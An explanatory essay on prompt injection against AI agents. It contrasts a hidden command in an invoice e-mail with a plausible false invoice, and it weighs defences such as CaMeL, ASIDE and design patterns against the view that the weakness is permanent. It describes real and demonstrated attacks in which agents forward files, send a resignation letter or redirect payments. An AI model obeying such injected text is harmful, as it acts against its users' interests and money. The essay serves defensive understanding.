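# Should AI systems be treated as gullible, like people, or as fixable software?

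## What it means to deceive an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and tools, such as an e-mail account, a web browser or a payment system, to carry out tasks for its user. Agents act on what they read, much of which is written by strangers. Someone who e-mails the user or publishes a web page that the agent visits can sometimes lead the agent to hand over private files or pay the wrong account. Security agencies, AI companies and academic researchers agree that this happens, but they disagree about what kind of problem it is. Some regard it as a software flaw that the maker should find and fix. Others compare it to employees falling for scams, which an organisation can make rarer and less harmful but cannot eliminate.

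Deceiving an AI agent means getting it to act against its user through the text it reads. "Deceive" is used here for convenience and doesn't imply anything about whether a program has beliefs.

### What the model receives

A language model is a program trained to continue text. It produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the sequence so far, so anything that influences the answer must be in that sequence. The developer's instructions (the "system prompt") usually come first, followed by the user's request, any documents the task requires, and the model's own earlier output.

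Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the text a model processes as a single continuous stream. Developers divide it with role tags, which mark where each stretch of text came from, such as the user, the model's own reasoning or a tool that fetched outside material. The tags also show which text takes priority. System instructions outrank the user's, and the model should use outside material as information but never follow instructions in it.

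Rank matters because the same words can be harmless or disastrous depending on who sends them. Ye and colleagues point out that a manager's request to transfer funds is routine, while a stranger's may be a catastrophe. Yet the tags are in the same stream as everything else, and a model has to learn in training to give them the right weight. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, attributes many of the security weaknesses in applications built on language models to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

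On its own, a model only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a program that treats certain outputs as commands to, for example, search a mailbox, open a page or send a payment. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this until the task is complete. A mistake can therefore have effects outside the conversation, and each round can bring in text by people whom neither the user nor the developer chose. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists places where the agent in the company's web browser may encounter hostile instructions, including e-mails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages.

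The same post describes a demonstration using a language model that OpenAI had trained to look for weaknesses in the agent. This automated attacker planted an e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user then asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted e-mail, treated its text as authoritative, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

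### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The attack in that inbox was a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI system reads that gets it to do something its user or operator did not ask for. The name dates from 2022 and alludes to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. US officials also use the term "agent hijacking" when the target is an agent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that the attacker creates something that looks like the data an agent ordinarily handles, such as an e-mail, a file or a website, and puts malicious instructions inside it. The attacker needs no account on the system and may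 never see it at work. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. They want an answer that the model's maker has trained it to refuse, and they word the request to get around that training. If this works, the model breaks its maker's rules and gives the user what they wanted. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise attributes the attack to a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI.

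People usually use jailbreaks to get something the model should refuse to anybody. An injected instruction, however, may call for an ordinary task that the agent is there to do, such as forwarding a message or paying a bill, and be wrong only because of who wrote it. On the face of it, training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not teach it to refuse ordinary ones that come from the wrong source.

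People in the field nonetheless use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection", complained in "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (2024) that people used the first term when they meant the second. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text, while a jailbreak is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a note on a NIST report of that name, Willison objected that the institute had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists jailbreaking under a wider heading, "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the system's primary user. Ye and colleagues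 count a jailbreak as prompt injection when it works by imitating a more privileged source.

Sources also define "direct" and "indirect" injection differently. NIST calls an injection indirect if it arrives through outside material, whatever its aim. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a vendor's page, calls an injection direct if it tries to make an e-mail agent take some action and indirect if it tries to mislead a security filter. A success rate for "prompt injection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attacks the testers ran. From here on, "prompt injection" means an attack on the user through material the system reads, and "jailbreak" means an attack by the user.

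### Words from fraud and words from software

People describe the deception of AI agents in two competing vocabularies. The older one comes from fraud. Social engineering is getting someone to act against their own or their employer's interest by deception, pressure or false identity. Official usage is sometimes narrower. NIST's *social engineering* glossary entry describes it as tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to obtain a click, a password or a payment. In one of the definitions in NIST's *phishing* entry, the perpetrator poses as a legitimate business or a reputable person.

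The other vocabulary comes from software engineering. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit, and a patch is a change that removes the vulnerability or blocks a known way to exploit it. Someone finds and reports the weakness, the maker issues a patch, and customers install it.

Calling an AI agent gullible implies a different remedy from calling it fixable software, and writers often choose between these descriptions before making an argument. OpenAI defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), introduces it as a class of application vulnerability, though he later warns against expecting the usual kind of fix.

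### Two dishonest invoices

Suppose a firm gives an AI assistant access to its e-mail and payment system. The finance manager asks the assistant to process the week's invoices. The assistant searches the mailbox, reads the supplier, amount and bank account from each invoice, and sends the payments.

In case A, one of the messages contains a command for the assistant to pay a different account. The mail program does not display the command, so the finance manager would see an ordinary invoice on opening the message. The assistant follows the command.

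In case B, the message contains a false invoice in the name of a real supplier, for a believable sum, with a fraudster's bank account. Nothing in the message is hidden or addressed to the assistant. The assistant pays the invoice, as a clerk might well have done.

Case A looks like a software fault. The assistant treated an outsider's text as an instruction from the user, and an engineer could identify the error without knowing anything about the firm's business. Case B looks like gullibility. The assistant did what the finance manager asked and properly used the invoice as information, but the information was false. Whether it should have paid depends on facts the message doesn't contain, such as whether the firm ordered the goods and whether the supplier has really changed banks. An assistant that never mistook outside text for an instruction would be safe in case A but would still pay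 the fraudster in case B.

Researchers have produced something close to each case. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, built a small e-mail summariser at the security company Forcepoint and sent it two messages that looked virtually identical on screen. One contained 472 hidden characters as well as 537 visible ones. The hidden text supplied false details and told the summariser not to mention their source. In all ten runs, the summary gave an invoice amount more than five times the real one, with no sign that anything was wrong. The test system merged the e-mail's headers and body into one string and had no safeguards, which Gibney calls the most vulnerable way to build it. Gibney set the model to vary its output as little as possible, so the ten runs are closer to one repeated result than to ten independent ones. The test illustrates the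 mechanism in case A clearly enough, but it doesn't show how often a commercial product would fail.

Fraudsters used the method in case B long before AI agents existed. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million messages in which attackers posed as top executives and told accounts payable staff to make payments of nearly $50,000. To avoid suspicion, they forged an earlier exchange between the executive and a well-known software supplier. A similar forgery can mislead a machine. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a later Forcepoint study, also led by Gibney, in which false content in an email thread altered an AI summary, although the thread contained no hidden text and nothing resembling a command. Forcepoint still calls this indirect prompt injection. It barely meets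 the definition given above, since the finance manager in case B asked for the firm's invoices to be paid, not forged ones. A stricter definition, which requires data to be mistaken for an instruction, would exclude it.

### Attacks that are both at once

Criminals can combine the cases in a single attack. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. Financial controllers received invoices for around $88,000 that appeared to have been approved by their own chief executive or a co-founder, along with a fabricated reply chain and a discount about to expire. This part of the attack is case B. The same messages also contained an invisible instruction for any e-mail agent that read them to forward the invoice to what appears to have been an accounts payable address at the target firm. Sublime tried the message on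 several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it.

The hidden command in this campaign would only have moved the invoice one step further into the firm, where a person or another program would still have had to accept it as genuine before any money was paid. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) relays a similar example from the security company Barracuda, in which hidden text in an invoice e-mail tells the AI summariser to list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent task. An employee who trusts the summary then wires the money. The program is fooled as in case A, and the employee, through the summary, as in case B.

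A command can also be visible and blend into an ordinary message. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The message reads like a colleague's friendly follow-up about a restructuring. It contains ordinary action items, assurances that the assistant is already authorized to handle employee records, and instructions to submit one employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests, in which the user had asked for thorough research on the day's e-mails. The text is a command, as in case A, but it works by being plausible, as in case B. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective real attacks increasingly look like this.

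First impressions of the two pure cases may also be misleading. The clerks in the Microsoft campaign faced an instruction from someone with no right to give it, which is also what goes wrong in case A, although no clerk obeys text that is not on the screen. Part of the remedy for case B may be ordinary software, such as a rule that holds any payment to an account the firm has not used before.

### The choice between treatments

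The *software view* is that an agent's being tricked is a defect its maker should find and repair. The *susceptibility view* is that such deception can be made rarer and less harmful but not eliminated, and that somebody must manage it. People often attach a further claim to the susceptibility view, the *human analogy*, which is that agents are tricked in much the way people are, so safeguards designed for people suit them. One can accept that the weakness is permanent and still doubt that it resembles human weakness.

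David C of the NCSC wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection may well never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Suppose the firm has lost its money and the finance manager calls the company that sold it the assistant. If a defect caused the loss, the firm can demand a patch and may ask why the company sold the product without one. If the cause was a susceptibility that everyone knew about, they will instead discuss how often such things happen, why the assistant could send so large a payment unchecked, and which company had agreed to bear the risk. The question is which conversation suits case A, which suits case B, and what the parties should say when the message in the inbox fits both cases.

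## The software view and what a real fix would be

A finance manager who demands a patch for the assistant is relying on an argument, even if nobody spells it out on the phone. It goes roughly like this:

1. The assistant did something that neither the firm nor the vendor intended.
2. The vendor controls how the assistant works and can change every copy of it.
3. Engineers have met flaws of this kind before and closed them by changing the design.
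4. The vendor should therefore close this one by design, and until it does, it is selling a defective product.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise for case A, in which the assistant obeys a hidden command. The second is also mostly right, and it distinguishes the assistant from staff, whom no employer can redesign. However, the vendor has often built the assistant on another company's language model and controls only its own part. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Without a precedent, it shows that a repair would be welcome but not that one is possible.

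*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company LaunchSafe, lists three precedents for prompt injection. In a buffer overflow, data too long for its allotted memory spills into the part that controls the program. In cross-site scripting, a web page runs an outsider's text as code. In SQL injection, a database does the same with text that someone typed into a form. In each case, a single channel carried both data and commands. According to the study, engineers cured these flaws with structures that stop data from ever counting as a command, not by getting better at recognizing malicious input.

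### How engineers closed SQL injection

SQL is a language for querying databases. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, illustrates the flaw with a program that looks up a user by name. The program takes the beginning of a query, pastes in whatever the visitor typed and adds a closing quotation mark. If the visitor types "anna", the database receives this:

`select * from users where username = 'anna'`

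The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. An attacker can type a quotation mark, which closes the name early, then a semicolon, which ends the query, and then a command to delete the table of users. The database receives a search for an empty name followed by a deletion, and it carries out both because nothing in the string shows that the deletion came from the visitor.

In a parameterised query, the program sends the database a template and supplies the visitor's text separately:

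`select * from users where username = ?`

The template alone determines the structure of the query, which is one search of one table with one blank to fill. The visitor's text then fills the blank as a value. If the attacker types the same string as before, the database looks for a user whose name is that whole string and finds none. No input can make the old attack work, because the commands are fixed before the input arrives, so the programmer doesn't have to recognise an attack or keep a list of dangerous characters.

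The parameterised query does not check whether the input is true. A visitor who types "anna" without being Anna still gets Anna's record, unless another part of the website verifies the visitor's identity.

David C dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and the peak of the attacks to around 2010. Better defaults came only after a decade of compromises and data leaks, and the flaw is now rare in websites. A sound fix existed for much of that time, but developers had to build it into their own applications rather than install a single patch.

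### The search for a parameterised prompt

People treated prompt injection as a vulnerability before it had a name. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company privately reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. That September, Riley Goodside published examples in which a sentence submitted for translation made GPT-3 do something else. Willison named the attack the next day. It closely resembled SQL injection because developers were building GPT-3 applications by pasting a user's text into a string of their own, much as in a vulnerable SQL query.

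Willison hoped for a similar fix, parameterised prompts, in which a developer would send the model instructions in one field and data in another. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, yet text in the input field could still take over the model. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the architecture language models had at the time.

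Separate fields work for a database because SQL has a grammar, and the database uses it to parse the template before handling the data. A language model has no comparable step. The contents of every field end up in one sequence of tokens, and the same learned process that extracts an amount from an invoice can also pick up an instruction from it. Training can make the model favour the developer's instructions, but it does not give the model a grammar that separates instructions from data.

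Some researchers have tried to build the separation between instructions and data into the model itself. A model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Normally the word "pay" gets the same vector whether the user typed it or an invoice contained it, and the model has to distinguish the two uses from context. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives them different vectors. If a token belongs to the data, the method groups the numbers in its vector into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees. The software around the model selects which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, so an outsider cannot turn data into an instruction by imitating the markers that usually separate them.

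They then trained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none of which contained an attack. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction among either the instructions or the data and checked whether the model obeyed it only when it was among the instructions. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for the same models with conventional markers. The average success rate of prompt injections fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on one set and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another.

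This is a considerable gain for so small a change, and it didn't require training the model against attacks. But unlike a parameterised query, ASIDE still lets some injections through. It guarantees that each token is labelled correctly, but the model's response to the label is learned, and the model can get it wrong. The tests also covered only single exchanges with small models, not agents working through a mailbox.

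### CaMeL and the hidden command

The alternative is to accept that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text and to build the separation around the model. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models, one that has tools but never reads strangers' text and one that reads that text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL system, published in 2025, develops this idea. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, describes CaMeL's parts in enough detail to follow the system through case A.

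The finance manager asks the assistant to process the week's invoices. A planner, called the privileged model, receives this request before any software opens an e-mail. It writes a short program that finds the invoices, extracts the supplier, amount and account number from each, and sends the payments. The planner never receives the e-mails or anything taken from them.

An interpreter, which is conventional software, not a model, runs the program. At the extraction step, it passes each message to the quarantined model, which has no tools and returns structured values, such as a name, a sum and an account number. The interpreter stores every value with a tag recording its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, which is code that allows or refuses the call based on the tool, the values and their tags.

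Suppose the hidden text is an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The planner cannot act on it because it never receives it. The quarantined model reads it but cannot send anything. The program contains no forwarding step, and nothing in an e-mail can add one. This is the closest thing agents have to a parameterised query, since the commands are fixed before the untrusted text arrives. The protection would hold even if the quarantined model followed every instruction it read.

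The hidden text in case A, however, only has to redirect a payment that the program already contains. The quarantined model may return the attacker's account number instead of the supplier's. The program would then run exactly as the planner wrote it, but the money would go to the attacker. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can still alter a variable's value in this way.

Only the policy can prevent that. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a payment if untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount. This would stop the attacker's payment, but also every legitimate one, because the legitimate account numbers came by e-mail too. To pay the firm's suppliers, the program would have to look up their account numbers in the firm's own register and check the amounts against the firm's purchase orders. Otherwise, somebody would have to approve each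 payment.

CaMeL therefore offers an unconditional guarantee about which actions can occur. Its guarantee about the values in those actions holds only if someone has written the right policy for every tool, as Girrens and Wang (2026) observe in *SPA*. Narisetty and colleagues add that CaMeL's developers showed two ways private information can leak through the program's behaviour, one of which uses errors that the attacker triggers.

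The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in settings such as banking and office work, with planted attacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kind it guards against succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which looks like a reasonable tradeoff for an assistant with access to a bank account.

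### Narrower agents

A few of CaMeL's designers joined a larger group to apply similar ideas to other agents. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with the current class of models, so they describe six patterns for building more limited agents that could.

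The strictest design is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the results, so outside text cannot reach it. This could work for a customer service agent that only sends people to the right settings page, but not for an invoice assistant, which has to read invoices.

Other patterns let untrusted text into the system but set the sequence of actions beforehand, either as a list or, as in CaMeL, as a program. Willison's two-model arrangement is a separate pattern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns leave a gap. If a user asks for today's schedule to go to the boss, an injection in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add a second e-mail, but it can rewrite the message. Context minimisation, another of the six, removes the user's own prompt before the model writes its reply, in case the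 user has pasted in something malicious.

The example for map-reduce, the last of the six, is an agent that has to find this month's invoices among a set of files and e-mail them to the accounting department. In a careless design, instructions in one malicious file can make the agent read other files and send their contents to the attacker. In the safer design, a separate model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice, so the most an attacker can do is get a malicious file treated as an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues remark that the attacker could achieve the same by supplying an actual invoice, which fairly describes case B.

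These patterns support the software view's claim that design can remove a class of attack. But they protect an agent by limiting what it can do, so the vendor of a general assistant cannot apply them as a patch and still sell the same assistant.

### What the guarantee costs

AgentDojo makes planning in advance look less limiting than it is. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. A typical task is to pay a bill stored in a named file, and the agent can foresee both steps, reading the file and sending the money. Their own benchmark has 60 tasks that average seven steps, and all of them depend on something the agent learns as it goes. They also require the agent to follow some instructions from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in first.

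CaMeL completed none of these tasks, according to *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence. *DRIFT* and AgentDyn share some developers, who had some interest in a test that exposes rigid planning, and few firms would give an agent only tasks of this sort. Still, a score of zero is hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue more broadly, in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, that separating data from instructions degrades behaviour that the context makes appropriate. For example, if a supplier wrote to an invoice assistant that this month's bill was on a web portal, the program would have no step for this unless the planner had foreseen it.

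Tracking the data also reduces how many tasks an agent completes, an effect Girrens and Wang measured. Their system, SPA, also writes a complete plan before reading anything, and it is meant for agents that keep information from one request to the next. With planning alone, it completed 53% of AgentDojo's tasks. When they switched on strict checks of where each value came from, attack success fell to zero, but the system completed only 29% of tasks. Most of the drop came from plans that the checks rejected because an important action depended on outside data, as paying an invoice does.

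Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write in advance what to do in each situation that might arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Stronger planners did substantially better, so the performance loss may shrink as models improve, but the guarantee does not depend on how capable the models are.

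Other work from 2026 tries to make the checks less obstructive. CaMeLoT examines the plan before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planner how, so that the planner can repair it. *APPA* (2026) automatically searches for a permitted way forward when a check blocks an action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts how often a person has to step in. In its tests, agents that tracked their data and asked for approval only when a call failed a check needed less human involvement to complete the same share of tasks. That matters to a firm whose finance manager would otherwise be approving payments all day, because a tired approver is more likely to miss a bad payment.

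Vendors would prefer to add protection to the agents they already have. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an attempt to do this with part of CaMeL's design, by placing a gate in front of existing agents' commands, with rules drawn only from the user's request. Across five models, the gate had no detectable effect on attack success. The researchers caution that this result is not evidence about CaMeL in full, but it suggests that the guarantee comes from rebuilding the agent and not from any one component.

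Retrofitting can work better than that. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an existing agent's tool calls against a set of rules, and found that it cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with the defence in mind did no better. But the team tried only one such attack and ran the agent on a small model. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45% to 27%. The researchers warn that developers have tested most defences of this type against fixed lists of attacks, a method that made earlier defences look stronger than they were.

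### The false invoice

In case B the e-mail contains no command. The planner writes the same program as before, and the quarantined model correctly extracts the supplier, the amount and the account number, but the account belongs to the fraudster. CaMeL's separation of planning from reading does not help here, because the fraudster has not tried to change the plan.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested how well existing defences cope with such attacks. The researchers built 90 cases in which the user's request says which source settles a question and someone else tries to settle it differently. In one, an agent has to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and set the refund using the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, while the buyer's evidence puts the figure at $1,074.99. The researchers wrote several versions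 of each attack with the same harmful aim. Some told the agent what to do, while others misstated a fact, invented a rule or claimed that the system would not accept a lower amount.

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time on average across five models that newer ones have since overtaken. False statements of fact succeeded slightly more often (18.6%) than direct requests (15.0%). A filter that detects and removes suspicious text cut the success rate of direct requests to 2.4%, but false statements of fact still worked 12.1% of the time. Progent, which had done so well in the LaunchSafe tests, hardly helped, and 15.4% of attacks still succeeded. Its rules mainly govern which tools an agent may use and how, and a refund uses the same tool whether the amount is right or wrong.

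CaMeL was the exception, with an attack success rate of 1.3%. Zhang and colleagues had written policies for it that accepted amounts and recipients only from trusted fields. But with no attack, CaMeL completed 13.3% of the tasks, compared with 95.3% for the undefended agent. Its low attack success rate is probably partly due to this, because an agent that completes so few tasks has little opportunity to pay the wrong person.

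The study's definition of an attack is as useful as its numbers. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a source has the authority to decide the matter in question, whether or not its text reads like an instruction. If the finance manager asks for bank details to be taken from the firm's supplier register, an e-mail has no authority over them. A program can enforce this by looking up the account in the register and ignoring the number on the invoice. The fraudster in case B would get nothing. Unless the firm also checked the invoice against its purchase orders, it might still pay the real supplier for goods it never ordered, but it could then ask that supplier for the money back.

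If the request instead tells the assistant to take the bank details from the invoice, the false number comes from the source the user chose. Zhang and colleagues call this misinformation, and detecting it usually takes independent evidence. So does checking a new supplier that is not yet in the register, or catching a real one that bills for work it has not done. Tags record where a value came from but cannot show that it is true, just as a parameterised query cannot show that the visitor is Anna.

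False information can also do harm without being entered into a payment. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The model reading the screen identified it as a cookie notice, and the program followed its planned step for dismissing one, so the agent landed on the attacker's website without departing from the plan. An assistant that only summarises e-mail takes no action that a policy could block. CaMeL's developers explicitly say that it does not aim to prevent misleading text, so it would not help an employee who wires money because of a corrupted summary.

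The software view is therefore right about an important part of the problem. A vendor can build an invoice assistant so that no e-mail can add to the actions the finance manager requested. Where the work is predictable, an assistant with this protection completes a few percentage points fewer tasks and uses nearly three times as many tokens, and a vendor that sells an assistant with access to payments should have to explain why it left the protection out. For an assistant that must respond to whatever it finds, the same protection currently removes much or all of its usefulness. Protecting the values in a payment as well adds to these drawbacks, unless the firm has its own record of whom it owes and where to send the money. With such a record, a designer can block both the hidden command in case A and the false account number in case B. Otherwise, the assistant has to decide whether to believe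 the invoice, and no known design makes that decision safe.

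## The view that susceptibility is permanent

An assistant that has to decide whether to believe an invoice will sometimes get it wrong. People who take the susceptibility view expect this to stay true whatever the vendor does, and most of them expect the same of assistants obeying hidden commands. They tend to make three claims: nobody can fully remove the weakness, it resembles human gullibility (the human analogy), and effort should therefore go into limiting the harm a tricked agent can do.

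These claims are largely independent. Even if the vendor expected to fix the weakness next year, a firm using the assistant today would want a cap on payments. If the weakness is permanent but unlike a clerk's, safeguards copied from the accounts department might be the wrong ones.

### Who claims what

In the NCSC's December 2025 post, David C argues that susceptibility is probably permanent. He usually hedges this claim with "may never", though he once says flatly that the risk can't be mitigated. He does not accept the human analogy, writing that a model only predicts the next token and does not understand text as a person does. He advises developers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of attacks, relying mainly on safeguards that don't themselves use a language model. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

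The agency has maintained this position. In its interim advice of August 2026, it warns firms not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). It recommends short-lived credentials, a way to halt an agent immediately and, for riskier uses, sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can reach). The advice followed incidents in which models acted without authorization, so deception is only one of the dangers it addresses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six agencies, likewise warns that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the language model at their core.

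In March 2026, OpenAI compared an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie about a refund that never arrived, or threaten the worker, and the employer expects some of them to succeed, so software caps the refunds a customer can receive and flags suspicious e-mails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would have in a similar situation and giving the agent the same ones. Its case for permanence is partly economic. It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says this won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

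*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, calls current models "far more gullible than people". A drive-through worker would not hand over the cash in the drawer because a customer included that instruction in an order. Schneier and Raghavan attribute this resistance to instinct, social norms, workplace procedures and a habit of stopping when something feels off. They recommend narrow agents that refer anything unusual to a manager. They are less consistent about whether the weakness is permanent, calling prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" and then admitting "We honestly don't know" whether an immune model is possible. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Schneier had still predicted that some researcher would one day separate data from commands.

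Willison uses "gullibility" more narrowly than Schneier and Raghavan do. In a 2024 Hacker News thread started by macOSCryptoAI, a commenter who is evidently Willison (the comment cites his blog as the writer's own) calls language models fundamentally gullible because they follow instructions "with little regard for the source". That describes case A, the hidden command. Schneier and Raghavan also include flattery, appeals to groupthink and false urgency, which are closer to the fraudster's methods in case B. Willison wrote in August 2026 that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for its coding agent, but wanted more independent confirmation. In the meantime, he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

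### Arguments for permanence

David C argues that, because of its architecture, a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and that training or markers only add a distinction on top. This means there is no guarantee that a model will resist an attack, but it does not show that attackers will always get through. A model could in principle become so good at judging where text came from that successful attacks took too much effort to find. A clerk also takes in a manager's orders and a stranger's letters the same way, by reading them, but can still judge who sent them. Schneier and Raghavan say that scientists do not yet know how much of the weakness is inherent and how much results from training. They regard models' overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, which a maker could change.

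Still, an attacker can try many times and may need only one success. In June 2026 Willison discussed a public challenge to extract a secret from an AI assistant by e-mail. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. He took this as a sign that the labs' training was working, but still advised against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. His advice depends only on the lack of a guarantee that attacks will fail, so it would be sound even if the weakness turned out to be curable.

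OpenAI makes a different argument, which would still hold if the architecture changed. Many companies sell filters meant to catch malicious text before it reaches the agent. According to OpenAI, these filters usually miss fully developed attacks like the restructuring e-mail that worked in half of its tests. Recognising such a message is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. A person or a machine reading the false invoice in case B would have the same difficulty. But this argument only covers what a reader can tell from the message, and the firm can also check its own records.

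Some outside experts go further and regard the weakness as part of what makes agents useful. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who says one could even call it "a feature, not a bug". An ordinary browser treats the web as untrusted by default, whereas an agent's browser lets web pages influence what it does next. An agent that ignored every outside request would be safer, but it couldn't finish jobs like those in AgentDyn. A complete cure is therefore unlikely for general-purpose agents, though the argument is weaker for an assistant with a fixed routine.

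### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection and think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an older term, "confused deputy", which means a trusted component that someone with fewer rights induces to misuse its authority. The standard account, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

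Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The customer presumably had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

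Hardy considers making the compiler check the file name but finds no check that works. Banning the whole directory would block people with legitimate access, and a list of sensitive files would need revising whenever someone added another. He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, with no way to specify which one to use.

His remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the output file. A customer without access to the billing file can't supply a capability for it. The compiler still doesn't check whether a request is legitimate, but it can no longer use Tymshare's authority to carry out a customer's request.

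David C accepts that engineers can fix this kind of deputy but doubts that they can fix a model. One part of the compiler's code writes the statistics and another writes the debugging output, so a programmer can give each the right authority. A model has no equivalent parts, so when the invoice assistant calls its payment tool, nothing in the model's computation reliably shows whether the call serves the finance manager or the sender of an e-mail.

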